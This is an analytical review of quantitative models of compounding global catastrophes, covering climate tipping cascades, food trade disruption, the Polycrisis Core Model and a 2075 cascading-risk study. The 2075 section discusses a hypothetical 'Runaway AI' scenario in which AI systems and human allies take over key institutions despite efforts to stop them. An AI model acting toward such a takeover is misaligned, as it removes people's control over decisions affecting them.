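*Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) updated the temperature ranges and added two elements: the parts of the East Antarctic ice sheet whose beds lie below sea level, and the sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger seas.

The simulations also include the effect of tipping on global temperature. Dieback of the Amazon raises it by 0.2 °C and loss of the Greenland ice sheet by 0.13 °C, while a collapse of the overturning circulation or of convection in the Labrador and Irminger seas lowers it by 0.5 °C.

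In the revised model, at least one element tips by 2 °C in 95% of runs, up from 61%. Most of the increase comes from the inputs. Without any links, the new ranges for the original four elements raise the share from 63% to 79%, and the two extra elements raise it to 86%. Cascades now occur in 63% of runs when d can go up to 1, and in 13% when its maximum is 0.1.

The temperature feedback makes large cascades slightly rarer, because the cooling from a collapsed circulation can keep the Amazon from tipping. It also allows the Amazon to start cascades, which it could not do in the 2021 model, though the ice sheets still start 78% of them. Greenland is counted as starting 42% of cascades but tips in only 36%, so it never tips in some of the cascades it supposedly starts. Bdolach and colleagues describe the strength of one of the new links as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen".

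In the 2021 model, temperatures only rose. Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades*, studied what happens when warming exceeds a target and later falls back. According to Stockholm University's *Overshooting climate targets could significantly increase risk for tipping cascades*, a temporary overshoot could increase the tipping risk of several elements by more than 70%, even if the temperature settles between 1.5 and 2 °C. Elements that respond slowly may survive a short overshoot but tip during a longer one.

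None of these runs predicts when a cascade would happen. An ice sheet takes millennia to disintegrate, so a simulated cascade that begins with Greenland shows the long-term changes that warming commits the world to, but little about what will happen this century. *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (2024), a review of the research, concludes that cascades cannot be ruled out over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. Above 2 °C, they could happen sooner and include the elements that change faster, the Amazon and the overturning circulation.

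### Two catastrophes and the trade in staple crops

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated how two kinds of disaster would affect food imports. They used United Nations records of production and trade in 2022 for wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which supply about 60% of the calories people eat. They traced re-exported crops back to the country that grew them. They also left out the smallest three quarters of trade flows, which barely changed the results because a few large flows make up most of the trade.

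The first disaster is a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. Fires send 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, which blocks sunlight and cools the land by up to 8 °C. The team took crop yields for the third year after the war, when harvests are worst, from an earlier modelling study by Xia and colleagues. Growing wheat in Russia becomes nearly impossible. Yields rise in some hot countries because of the cooling, and the team capped these gains at a level that still lets wheat yields double.

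The second is the loss of industrial infrastructure worldwide. A solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude, coordinated cyber attacks or an extreme pandemic could disable electricity grids and stop the production of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues had estimated yields for the first year, when farmers still have some stocks of these inputs, and for later years, when they have none. Jehn and colleagues used the estimates for later years. Countries with intensive farming lose the most because they depend most on these inputs.

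The team chose 37 million tonnes of soot because that amount makes the median loss of wheat yield similar in both disasters. Any large difference in wheat imports must therefore come mainly from where the losses fall.

Both disasters lie far outside recorded experience. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) examined harvests from 1961 to 2023 and found that a typical country's harvest fell by about 30% in its worst year, usually because of drought. Worldwide falls of more than 5% were rare. The trade model therefore can't be tested against any past year with losses on the scale it assumes.

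### How lost harvests become lost imports

Under the simulation's trade rule, if a country's yield falls by 30%, all its exports fall by 30%, and no country finds a new supplier.

Suppose an importer buys 80 tonnes from country A and 20 from country B. If yields fall by 45% in both, it receives 55 tonnes. If they fall by 80% in A and 10% in B, the average fall across the two countries is still 45%, but the importer receives only 34 tonnes. Uneven losses do more damage when they hit the main exporter hardest, as happens after the simulated nuclear war.

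| Crop | Import losses after infrastructure loss | Import losses after nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% for most countries, 40–60% for some in Africa and Europe | Up to 100% for countries such as the United States, Norway and Mongolia |
| Rice | Around 20–30% for most countries | 30–50% |
| Maize | Spread evenly around the world | Most or all imports for nearly every country in the Northern Hemisphere |
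| Soya beans | Roughly 20–40% for most countries | Heavy for customers of the United States, lighter for customers of Brazil |

China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt, which buy from Russia and Central Asia, lose the most wheat by tonnage. Türkiye alone loses about 8 million tonnes after the nuclear war. Australia is then the only major wheat exporter left, while India grows more wheat than any other country but consumes most of it. Rice trade holds up better because India, the leading exporter, stays fairly warm and uses comparatively little fertiliser and fuel.

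The team used an algorithm to group countries that trade more with one another than with the rest. To measure how much each country's group changed, they divided the number of members common to the old and new groups by the number in either group, then subtracted the result from one. If a country's group had 10 members before and 12 afterwards, with 6 in common, the change would be 1 − 6/16, or about 0.63.

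After infrastructure loss, most wheat groups survive, though those of the United Kingdom, Ireland, Iran, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo change completely. After the nuclear war, the group changes for nearly half of all countries. The group containing Russia spreads across the Balkans and most of North Africa because the algorithm regroups countries by the trade flows that remain. The model creates no new trade, so Russia has not gained customers.

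The amount of soot affects food imports more than which countries drop out of the market. With 5 million tonnes of soot, some countries lose half their maize imports, and with 150 million tonnes, most countries lose nearly all imports of every crop. Removing India and Pakistan, or Russia and the United States, from the market in the 37-million-tonne scenario makes little further difference to total imports, because the cold has already caused most of the loss.

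### When both disasters happen together

Jehn and colleagues also simulated both shocks together, since a nuclear war could darken the sky and destroy industry at once. In that scenario, many countries lose 70–100% of their food imports. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction term is negative by this measure. The team explains that where the cold has already ruined harvests, losing fertiliser does little further damage.

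Measuring losses as a percentage of imports makes this result almost inevitable, because no country can lose more than 100%. If one disaster removes 80% of imports and the other would remove 30% of what is left, the total loss is 86%, well below the sum of 110%. Hunger could still compound, as in the earlier example of two shocks that each halve a food supply.

ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after disasters, describes a real case on its page *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*. Locusts swarmed across parts of Africa and Asia while COVID-19 lockdowns restricted the movement of workers, and ALLFED says that together they strained food supplies far more than either might have alone. The page gives no figures and does not claim that the combined strain exceeded the sum of the two separate strains. But the case shows how people's response to one crisis can affect another, which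 the trade model does not include.

### Measurement and judgement in the two models

| | Tipping elements | Food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Past climates, recent ice loss and ocean temperatures, which inform the thresholds | Crop production and trade in 2022 |
| Calculated with other models | Many of the thresholds, and the direction of several links | Yield losses in both disasters |
| Judged or assumed | Strength of each link, overall scale of the links | Exports fall in proportion to yields, no new suppliers |
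| Human response | None | None |

Most of the link strengths in the first model come from a survey of experts that Kriegler and colleagues published in 2009. The experts estimated how much the probability of one element tipping would change if another tipped. For Greenland's effect on the overturning circulation, their estimates ranged from no change to a tenfold increase. Wunderling and colleagues used these factors directly as values of s, from 1 to 10.

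The conversion is questionable because a factor of 1 means Greenland has no effect, but s = 1 in the equation still gives a push. At d = 1 that push is 0.2, more than half the push needed to tip an element. The model therefore makes the weakest case stronger than the experts did. Wunderling and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for more detailed models to test, and these numbers can't support much more than that.

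The trade model is better supported by data, since grain flows are recorded. Its weak point is how it calculates the drop in exports after a failed harvest, which depends on what governments do. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 60 and exports 40. If it loses 30% of its harvest, it has 70 tonnes left, and in the model its exports also fall by 30%, to 28 tonnes. A government that fed its own people first would export only 10 tonnes, a fall of 75%. After a 40% loss, it would export nothing. Russia's export ban in 2010 shows that governments do restrict exports after a bad harvest.

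Jehn and colleagues therefore regard their results as the minimum disruption to expect, unless people turn to new foods. But the model leaves out other responses that could reduce the disruption. Farmers could plant hardier winter wheat, and people could eat grain that now feeds animals. New suppliers are less likely to help quickly, because countries mostly strengthened their existing trade links after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

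The ranking of the two disasters is uncertain for the same reason. Nuclear war looks worse in the simulation only because the team counted lost harvests and nothing else. Without fuel, the world would also struggle to run tractors and ships, and Jehn and colleagues accept that this could make infrastructure loss the greater catastrophe.

The tipping model leaves people out in a different way. The modellers set the temperature, so the model doesn't account for people cutting emissions when Greenland's ice begins to melt, or burning more fuel to cope with a colder Europe. Over the thousands of years an ice sheet takes to melt, those choices could matter more than any of the link strengths.

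## The Polycrisis Core Model: scenarios for 2040 from cross-impact scores

The tipping and trade models leave out how governments and voters would respond, largely because nobody has reliable equations for those responses. The Polycrisis Core Model applies cross-impact analysis to the world in 2040, and covers politics, war and inequality as well as energy, food and climate. A team at the Cascade Institute, led by Thomas Homer-Dixon, built it around eleven global systems.

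### The eleven systems, and where AI fits

The Cascade Institute gives each system between three and five possible states.

| System | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Economy | Laissez-faire growth, guided growth, low growth, managed contraction, unmanaged failure |
| Type of polity | Strong democracy, illiberal democracy, strong autocracy, weak autocracy, no central state ("nonocracy") |
| World order | Fragmentation, multipolarity, consolidated blocs, multilateral rules-based order, thick global governance |
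| Inequality | Low or high between countries, combined with low or high within them |
| Conflict and security | Low violence, widespread non-state violence, civil or proxy war, international war, great-power war |
| Energy | Fossil-fuel dependence, peak oil and gas, green-technology breakthrough, low-carbon contraction |
| Climate | Warming by 2100 of less than 2.5 °C, 2.5–4 °C, or more than 4 °C |
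| Health | High, medium or low burden of disease |
| Food | Industrial production as now, high-technology breakthrough, agro-ecological production, variable regional production, failed industrial production |
| Transport | Fit for the future, fit for now, fragmented and failing |
| Information technology | Limited, managed or unmanaged rollout |

That makes 45 states. Choosing one for each system gives 4,050,000 possible scenarios.

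AI is not one of the model's eleven systems. The model can represent it only as part of information technology, whose three states describe how widely a technology spreads and whether anyone manages that spread. No state distinguishes AI from other software or represents an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Adding AI as a twelfth system with three states would require 270 new scores, because each new state would need one score for its effect on each of the 45 existing states and another for the reverse effect.

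### How cross-impact balance analysis works

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for problems in which experts understand the connections but cannot express them as equations. Experts score the direct effect of each state of one system on each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes) (Weimer-Jehle, 2009, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*). To check a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of a system receives from the other systems' states in that scenario. The scenario is *consistent* if every system is in the state with the highest total, or tied for it.

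In symbols, write C_ij(k, l) for the effect of state k of system i on state l of system j, and z_i for the state of system i in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

for every system j and every alternative state l.

Suppose there are only two systems. Geopolitics can be cooperative or rivalrous, and AI governance can be coordinated between countries or fragmented. The table contains made-up scores, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns.

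| | Cooperative | Rivalrous | Coordinated | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative geopolitics | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Rivalrous geopolitics | – | – | −3 | +3 |
| Coordinated AI governance | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Fragmented AI governance | −1 | +1 | – | – |

Each pair of scores adds up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this and the Cascade Institute requires it, so that an expert who thinks one outcome becomes more likely must also say which becomes less likely.

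| Scenario | Geopolitics favoured | AI governance favoured | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and coordinated | Cooperative | Coordinated | Yes |
| Cooperative and fragmented | Rivalrous | Coordinated | No |
| Rivalrous and coordinated | Cooperative | Fragmented | No |
| Rivalrous and fragmented | Rivalrous | Fragmented | Yes |

An expert might raise the effect of fragmented AI governance on cooperation from −1 to +1, arguing that fragmentation would frighten rival powers into working together. Its effect on rivalry then falls from +1 to −1, so that the two scores still sum to zero. Fragmentation now favours cooperation, so rivalry with fragmented governance is no longer consistent, and the good scenario is the only consistent one left.

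Another expert might keep the original scores for fragmentation but argue that common rules would give rivals something new to fight over. Reversing the two scores for coordinated governance leaves only the bad scenario consistent. If both experts' changes are applied, no scenario is consistent. All of these arguments are reasonable, and the result depends on which ones are accepted.

### From inconsistent scenarios to basins

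A procedure called *succession* changes an inconsistent scenario step by step, moving systems into the states that the scores favour. In the original example, cooperative geopolitics with fragmented governance is inconsistent in both systems. Under the *global* rule, both switch at once, giving rivalrous geopolitics with coordinated governance. That scenario is also inconsistent in both, so the systems keep switching back and forth indefinitely.

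Under the *local* rule, only the system with the largest gap between its current total and its highest total switches. The gap is 4 for AI governance and 2 for geopolitics, so governance becomes coordinated and the scenario settles into the good outcome. A scenario that starts with rivalry and coordinated governance settles into the bad outcome under the same rule.

A consistent scenario's *basin* is the set of scenarios that end up at it, and its *weight* is the number of scenarios in that basin. In the example, each basin contains two scenarios under the local rule but only one under the global rule. Weimer-Jehle points out that the choice of rule can change the weights but not which scenarios are consistent.

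### Ten ways to decline and one to improve

In the August 2025 version, only 11 of the 4,050,000 scenarios were consistent. The Cascade Institute grouped nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", worlds with low growth, high inequality and organised violence. Another, "Mad Max", is a general collapse. The last is the "Hope attractor", in which strong democracies cooperate and new technology improves energy and food.

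The nine scenarios are less varied than their number suggests. Two of them, for instance, differ only in that one has 2.5–4 °C of warming and the other more than 4 °C. Both can be consistent only if the other ten systems favour the two levels of warming equally. Comparing all nine in this way leaves four patterns, each with a tie in one system, so the model found only six kinds of stable world.

Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, describes three of the 11 consistent scenarios in the April 2026 version.

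| | Illiberal blocs | Mad Max | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Illiberal democracy | No central state | Strong democracy |
| World order | Consolidated blocs | Fragmentation | Multilateral rules-based order |
| Information technology | Unmanaged rollout | Limited rollout | Managed rollout |
| Warming by 2100 | 2.5–4 °C | 2.5–4 °C | 2.5–4 °C |
| Scenarios in the basin | 1,674,576 | 688,451 | 51,733 |
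| Total impact score | 66 | 103 | 85 |
| Wellbeing, out of 44 | 17 | 7 | 41 |

The *total impact score* is the sum of the scores for how strongly the states in a scenario support one another. Homer-Dixon treats it as the depth of the scenario's basin, which the Institute's diagrams of stresses and triggers did not quantify. The Hope scenario has a high score, but Mad Max has a higher one, so by this measure a collapsed world would be the hardest to leave.

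The team rated each state from 0 to 4, and the wellbeing figures are sums of these ratings. As in the risk network, addition rules out excess harm, so the model's results can suggest that bad conditions keep one another in place, but not that they do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects.

### Which systems drive the others

Homer-Dixon gives most weight to democracy. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar he gave in November 2025, reports his view that without democratic government "there appears no way" to Hope. It treats this as a clear target for policy.

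In August 2025, Hope was the only consistent scenario with strong democracy, but it was also the only one with low inequality, low violence and a low burden of disease. The list of scenarios alone cannot show which of these, if any, drives the others. Weimer-Jehle shows that such patterns can mislead, using an example of five people who influence one another's opinions. Tom's and Ray's opinions are correlated across the consistent scenarios, although neither man influences the other directly.

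Two of the nine decline scenarios combined a managed rollout of information technology with international war between consolidated blocs, so managing technology well was not enough for a good outcome.

An analyst has to follow the scores through all the indirect links to find the drivers. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) derives a formula for this and applies it to a 15-system model of the energy transition. The paper warns that a push on one system can eventually reverse its own effect through the wider network, which nobody could see from the individual scores.

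### Who supplied the scores

The matrix contains 1,832 scores, one for each cell. Because each group of scores must add up to zero, 450 of them are determined by the rest, leaving 1,382 free judgements. Some scores are zero, which can mean that the team saw no effect, saw opposing effects that cancel out, or was too uncertain to choose a direction.

The Institute's team made the judgements in spring 2025, after 18 months of preliminary work, using data, published studies and other expert knowledge. Homer-Dixon lists nine team members for the 2026 version and credits four of them with contributing judgements or descriptions of the systems. The World Economic Forum's network drew on more than 1,000 experts, who answered much simpler questions. A small team can discuss each score and keep definitions consistent, but its members are likely to make the same mistakes.

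Another difficulty is that the Cascade Institute uses larger scores to mean greater confidence that an influence exists, whereas in Weimer-Jehle's method they mean a stronger influence. If the team is certain of three trivial influences in favour of a state, each scored +3, and moderately confident of one overwhelming influence against it, scored −2, the total is +7, which favours the state despite the overwhelming influence against it. Confidence and strength probably often go together, but they might not in the case of a war.

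Even if the scores measured strength, they would be hard to add. Ross and colleagues note that they are ordinal, so they rank influences without fixing the distances between them. If one state receives a single +3 (strong) and another receives two scores of +2 (moderate), the second has the higher total, 4 to 3. But if a strong influence is two and a half times as large as a moderate one, the first should have the higher total, 5 to 4.

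### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Cascade Institute's undated explainer *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an earlier plan with ten systems. The team has revised the model several times since August 2025.

| Date | Consistent scenarios | Scenarios leading to collapse | Scenarios leading to Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 539,844 | 11,118 |
| November 2025 | 11 | About 500,000 | About 100,000 |
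| April 2026 | 11 | 688,451 | 51,733 |
| August 2026 | 10 | 677,000 | About 67,000 |

*Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), the presentation behind the last row, calls four important outcomes Hope, High-tech Autocracy, Deterioration and Collapse.

The size of Hope's basin has varied by a factor of nine in a year, partly because the succession rule changed. The August 2025 weights came from the global rule, under which about 460,000 scenarios did not settle in any of the 11 stable scenarios, presumably because most ended in cycles. The April 2026 version used a local rule that also forbids impossible jumps. For example, transport cannot go from "fit for the future" to "fragmented and failing" without passing through "fit for now".

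The scores must have changed as well, because energy in the collapse scenario went from a low-carbon contraction to mostly fossil fuels, and a new succession rule cannot alter a consistent scenario. Hope remained consistent through all these revisions, which is better evidence for it than the size of its basin in any one version.

Publication has been slower. The August 2025 synopsis included the full matrix, and in November Homer-Dixon spoke of 200 pages of supporting rationale and a paper in preparation for *Nature*. In April 2026 he still described releasing the rationale as a future step. Until it appears, outsiders can see the team's judgments but cannot properly check the reasoning behind them.

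### How sensitive the result is to the scores

The August 2025 output includes the smallest lead that any state in a scenario has over its closest rival, which is a useful measure of the scenario's fragility. This lead was 0 for all nine decline scenarios because they contained ties, 1 for Mad Max and 2 for Hope. In the system where Hope's lead was 2, lowering one supporting score by 2 and raising the rival's by 2 would have removed Hope from the list.

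The Cascade Institute argues that errors in the scores are generally unbiased and will tend to cancel out. Random errors partly cancel, but errors from a shared outlook do not cancel at all. Even random errors don't cancel enough to make a lead of 2 reliable. If each score is typically wrong by one point and the errors are independent, the total of ten scores is typically wrong by about 3 points, and the gap between two totals by about 4.5.

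Homer-Dixon's August 2026 presentation reports that the team checked its scores by teaching Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, how the Core Model works and asking it to produce and justify its own scores. After eight hours, 40% of Claude's scores were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. Claude's matrix had six consistent scenarios, of which five were bad and one was almost the same as Hope.

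Many of the scores could match by chance, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that in both matrices 40% of the scores are 0, 30% are 1 or −1, 20% are 2 or −2, and 10% are 3 or −3. Two scorers choosing at random would then agree exactly 23% of the time and be within one point 55% of the time. Claude did better than that, but it learned from much of the same literature that the team used, so its scores are not independent of theirs. It is more encouraging that Hope nearly survived differences that reduced the number of consistent scenarios from ten to six. A stronger test would be to give the blank matrix to several groups of experts with different politics and see whether Hope appears in most of their results.

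### Why a large basin is not a high probability

The 2025 synopsis calls the consistent scenarios "the world's most probable futures" because they are stable. But stability only means that the world would tend to stay in a scenario once it got there. A collapsed world, for example, could be very hard to leave but still unlikely to come about.

The weights can't replace the missing probabilities because they count every possible starting point equally, although the world starts from only one. They also depend on how many states the team divided each system into. If the team split "medium burden of disease" into two nearly identical states, the number of scenarios containing a medium burden would double, and some basins would grow without any change in the world.

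Which basin contains the present world matters more. In the August 2026 version, the present world drifts to Deterioration unless people intervene, as do about 1.8 million other scenarios. The present world is therefore inconsistent in the model, which shows that inconsistent worlds occur. The method puts no limit on how long they last, so the world of 2040 could easily be inconsistent too.

Other researchers have tried to add probabilities. Ross and colleagues describe versions that choose each succession step partly at random, and others that convert the experts' judgements into a network of conditional probabilities. These versions give decision-makers more of the information needed to calculate risk, but they require more from the experts, who may not know the probabilities.

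### The missing path from today to 2040

Homer-Dixon wants to use the model to plan a route to Hope. His team looks for the scenarios in Hope's basin that are closest to the present, measured in steps between states. In April 2026, one of them was only two material and two social steps away. The August presentation proposes reaching such a scenario by 2040, after which the world's own feedback would move it to Hope.

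A gap of four steps could still take a lot of effort to close, because steps do not measure effort. Moving the whole world from a medium to a low burden of disease counts as one step, and so does making its transport fit for the future. The count leaves out what either change would cost, who would oppose it and how long it would take.

The second stage relies on succession, which Homer-Dixon himself has called only "an analogue of time". The order in which systems change depends on the size of the gaps in the scores, so a government could fall before an energy grid wears out merely because the team was more confident about what would cause the government's fall. Ross and colleagues object more generally that experts' scores establish only the direction and rough size of an influence, and should not be treated as measured rates of change. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026),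 which extends the method to shocks and several time periods, more modestly describes the result as "structured expert judgement stepped through time".

Without using succession, Ross and colleagues also calculate how much effort a transition would take and in what order its parts would respond. Their estimates still depend on the experts' scores, so they clarify what the scores imply but cannot show that the scores are right.

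### What the method offers in return

Homer-Dixon argues that because system dynamics models need measured data, they tend to focus on physical processes and leave out social ones or represent them badly. Historians and political scientists know something about what happens when states fail, even if they cannot write it as an equation. Cross-impact scores let a modeller use that knowledge together with evidence about energy and disease.

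A computer can check all 4 million scenarios, and a reader can verify any one by hand, adding up 11 small tables of scores.

That makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who doubts the importance of democracy can examine the 40 scores for the effects of strong democracy and the 40 for what promotes or hinders it. They can change the scores they reject and rerun the model in ScenarioWizard, the software the Institute used. They can then see whether the conclusion that Hope requires democracy depends on those scores.

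## The 2075 cascading risks model and an agent-based simulation of compounding shocks

The Core Model describes states the world could settle into, but not when it would reach them. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) instead schedule catastrophes between 2025 and 2075 and draw the economic curves that follow. Their model combines AI, synthetic biology (the redesign of living organisms), climate change, war and economic collapse. They conclude that the world would recover from any one catastrophe, but that three to five together could put it on a path towards extinction. In a more abstract simulation from 2026, failures spread through a network of 800 units. Harm compounds in both models, so it is important to know how much of the compounding the modellers built in.

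### Five stories turned into growth rates

The five scenarios come from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075*, which presents them as stories in short texts and videos for survey participants. To turn the stories into numbers, Undheim and Ahmad picked one or two key events from each and decided how much those events would change growth rates. A "high" change raises or lowers a growth rate by 50%, a "medium" one by 30% and a "low" one by up to 10%.

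| Scenario | Story | Main changes to growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and collapse | Fusion power brings a long boom, which ends in a sudden contraction | Up 50% in 2030–50, down 50% in 2050–75 |
| Climate cataclysm | Warming heads for 4 °C, and a drought in 2055 destroys half of food production | Down 30% in 2040–75, with a 50% cut in 2055 |
| Runaway AI | AI systems and their human allies take over key institutions from 2050 | Up 50% in 2050–75, but down 50% for social indicators |
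| Synthetic biology in the wild | Two laboratory leaks contaminate water and ecosystems | Down 50% in 2040–75, except for science and the economy |
| World War III | A war in 2055 leads to nuclear winter and mass starvation | Down 50% in 2055–75, with GDP 80% below its 2025 level by 2070 |

A high negative shock cuts the growth rate by 50%, which slows growth but leaves it positive. World GDP grew by about 3.5% a year from 1961 to 2021, so such a shock slows it to 1.75%. Undheim and Ahmad confirm that most single shocks are slowdowns of this kind. The war is an exception because it takes GDP 80% below its 2025 level. Halving growth could not produce that fall, so it has to be added to the model separately.

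The changes apply to 19 indicators across six dimensions, counting environment and health separately. The team narrowed the list from 64 because data were scarce and many candidates overlapped.

| Dimension | Indicators, with past growth per year where given |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Transistors per chip (41%), connected devices (11%), cost of sequencing a genome (−20%), submarine cables (16%), energy use (2%) |
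| Governance | Geopolitical risk, armed conflicts involving states (2%), quality of government (0.5%), military spending as a share of GDP (−0.7%) |
| Economy | Patent applications (4%), trade as a share of GDP (1%), GDP (3.5%), industrial robots |
| Social dynamics | Population (2%), migrants as a share of population (3%), human development (1%) |
| Environment and health | Carbon dioxide concentration (0.4%), wildlife populations (−2%), adult obesity (3%) |

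Extending such trends for 50 years is risky. With 2% annual growth, the world would have about 22 billion people in 2075, and with 41% annual growth, a chip would have 29 million times as many transistors. Undheim and Ahmad accept that some of the rates are unrealistic and say they adjusted the projections slightly.

The list also mixes indicators whose growth is good with ones whose growth is bad. If growth halves "across indicators", obesity, armed conflict and carbon dioxide all rise more slowly, which is an improvement. A modeller has to invert such curves before adding them to the rest, and the team mentions doing so for one ecological curve. The 19 indicators matter less than their number suggests, because the team used changes in growth as a proxy for every kind of impact and acknowledges that it modelled the effect of all the forces only on economic growth and decline.

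### How the model combines catastrophes

Undheim and Ahmad ran four combinations. One pairs runaway AI with synthetic biology, another pairs it with the climate cataclysm, and a third adds the climate cataclysm and a crisis of governance to growth and collapse. In the "monster" scenario, everything goes wrong. They built the combined runs in three steps:

1. They merged the indicators for each dimension into an index, giving more weight to the ones they considered more important. GDP has the largest weight in the economic index.
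2. They gave the indices negative growth rates, with minimal rebound before 2075.
3. For the monster scenario, they multiplied the downward effect by 1.1 to 1.3.

Step 2 largely determines the outcome. Suppose an economic index stands at 100 in 2050 and would normally grow by 3.5% a year. To show the effect of a reversal, this example uses a made-up growth rate of −2%.

| Case | Growth per year | Index in 2075 |
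|---|---|---|
| No shock | 3.5% | 236 |
| One shock that halves growth | 1.75% | 154 |
| Two such shocks, with the slowdowns added together | 0% | 100 |
| Two shocks, with growth set to −2% | −2% | 60 |
| The same, with a multiplier of 1.3 | −2.6% | 52 |

Adding the two slowdowns stops growth but causes no decline. The fall from 100 to 60 comes entirely from the decision to make growth negative. The multiplier, which looks like the model's interaction effect, takes off only another 8 points.

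The modeller's choice of growth rate also determines whether the harm compounds. One shock causes a loss of 82 points by 2075, so two would cause a loss of 164 if the losses added up. With growth set to −2%, two shocks cause a loss of 176 points, which is 12 more than the sum, so the interaction term is positive. With growth set to zero, the loss is 136 points, which is 28 less than the sum, and the term is negative.

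### Where the three findings come from

Undheim and Ahmad find that the world recovers from a single catastrophe within about 25 years, but this follows from how they modelled single shocks. Using the Great Depression as a guide, they assumed that the effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. This is a strong assumption in the war scenario, where GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 and barely recovers to the 2025 level by 2075. That would take growth of 38% a year while governments across the industrialised world are collapsing.

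When several catastrophes strike close together around 2050, the model shows no visible recovery within 25 years. The second step rules out much of a recovery in advance. Undheim and Ahmad contrast this result with the sharp recovery after the Great Depression, which they say their modelling "does not allow for". The model also stops in 2075, so its results would look the same whether the economy recovered in 2080 or never did.

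The paper gives different figures for how many catastrophes are needed for a path towards extinction. The abstract gives three to five with a modest interaction effect, and the conclusion gives two or more. When the team assumed that two catastrophes simply do twice the damage of one, severe effects began only with five to seven. The number mainly reflects the assumed interaction between catastrophes. For example, if each catastrophe does 10 units of damage and decline becomes irreversible at 60, it takes six catastrophes to reach the limit when the damage simply adds up. If every pair adds another 5 units, it takes four, and if every pair adds 10, it takes three.

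It also depends on what counts as one catastrophe. The war story includes nuclear winter, financial collapse and revolutions, any of which could have been its own scenario. Undheim and Ahmad describe growth and collapse as, in effect, a cascade. Dividing the war into four events would turn one catastrophe with a recovery into four simultaneous ones.

"A path towards extinction" here means a steep economic decline. The model does not link lower output to deaths, and even the monster scenario stops well before extinction, as the authors acknowledge. If world GDP grew by 3.5% a year until 2050, it would then have to shrink by 3.4% a year for 25 years to return to its 2025 size, at which the world supported more than 8 billion people. A collapse could still kill a great many people if it destroyed harvests or public order, but the death toll would depend on food and government, not on GDP alone.

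Undheim and Ahmad also report support for their hypothesis that two or more hazards would drastically increase the odds of an existential catastrophe. Their runs don't estimate those odds, because every event was scheduled. A companion study, *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023), reported that 145 surveyed experts did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, although they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. The survey measures only opinion, but its results were not fixed by the scenarios, and they conflicted with the scenarios' 2075 date.

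### Runaway AI and rising GDP

In the runaway AI scenario, people try and fail to stop AI from taking over key institutions. By 2070, the governing class consists of human-AI hybrids, and conflicts between states have increased dramatically. GDP still rises, and a growth rate 50% above normal for 25 years would leave the world economy in 2075 about 52% larger than it would be without the takeover.

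This is a reasonable economic assumption, because advanced AI could produce a great deal whoever controls it. But it makes GDP a poor measure of the harm, since GDP counts output regardless of who receives it or who makes the decisions. Here, only certain elites enjoy the rapid growth, and most people lose their say over the future. The synthetic biology scenario has the same problem. GDP stays at or above its normal path while ecosystems fail, because the team assumed that new biotechnology markets would offset the losses and left out long-term ecological effects.

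Using GDP also distorts the interaction term. In the earlier example, runaway AI alone would raise the 2075 index from 236 to 359, a "loss" of −123. A second catastrophe that halves growth lowers it by 82. The two separate losses add up to −41, so if the combined run ends at 60, a loss of 176, the interaction term is 176 − (−41) = 217. More than half of that arises because the model counts an AI takeover as a gain when it happens alone, so the term greatly overstates how much the risks compound.

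### What the authors concede

Undheim and Ahmad present their work as a set of if-then conditions rather than a prediction. They say they did not trace how one event leads to the next, and they call for later studies that model mortality and use up to 1,000 times as many indicators. They also note that government efforts shortened the Great Depression, so their recovery pattern already includes a policy response. They chose not to build a complex systems model, mostly because its results would have been harder to interpret.

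The modellers expect a fuller simulation to produce much worse outcomes, since it would include more interactions. But it would also include more ways for people to adapt, so this is far from certain. Adding indicators would not help if the modellers still imposed a negative growth rate on each one.

Some of the stories contain mechanisms that researchers could test. For example, officials who are busy recovering from a climate disaster may neglect the safety of industrial plants. A study could compare inspections or accidents in regions with and without a recent disaster. If inspections fell, a model could calculate the combined damage from the measured drop instead of assuming it.

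### Polyuncertainty

*From Risk to Polyuncertainty* (Lounkaew, 2026), a September preprint that has not passed peer review, derives large failures from rules for individual units. Lounkaew, an economist at Thammasat University in Bangkok, uses *polyuncertainty* for a condition in which institutions face several uncertainties that affect one another and keep changing, even when no crisis is under way. A polycluster is a set of risks, while polyuncertainty describes the situation of the people who have to manage them.

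A case must have five attributes to qualify: several uncertainties at once, links between them, change over time, the potential for cascades, and limited power to predict or control events. An isolated earthquake on a known fault does not qualify, even if it kills many people.

Lounkaew's main example is the flood in the Thai city of Hat Yai in November 2025. The water damaged at least 90% of the city's 300 hotels, and arrivals from Malaysia through the southern land crossings fell by more than 55% in December. Firms outside the flooded districts also lost trade because the flood changed how travellers saw the whole city. An estimate based on water depth would not have included those losses.

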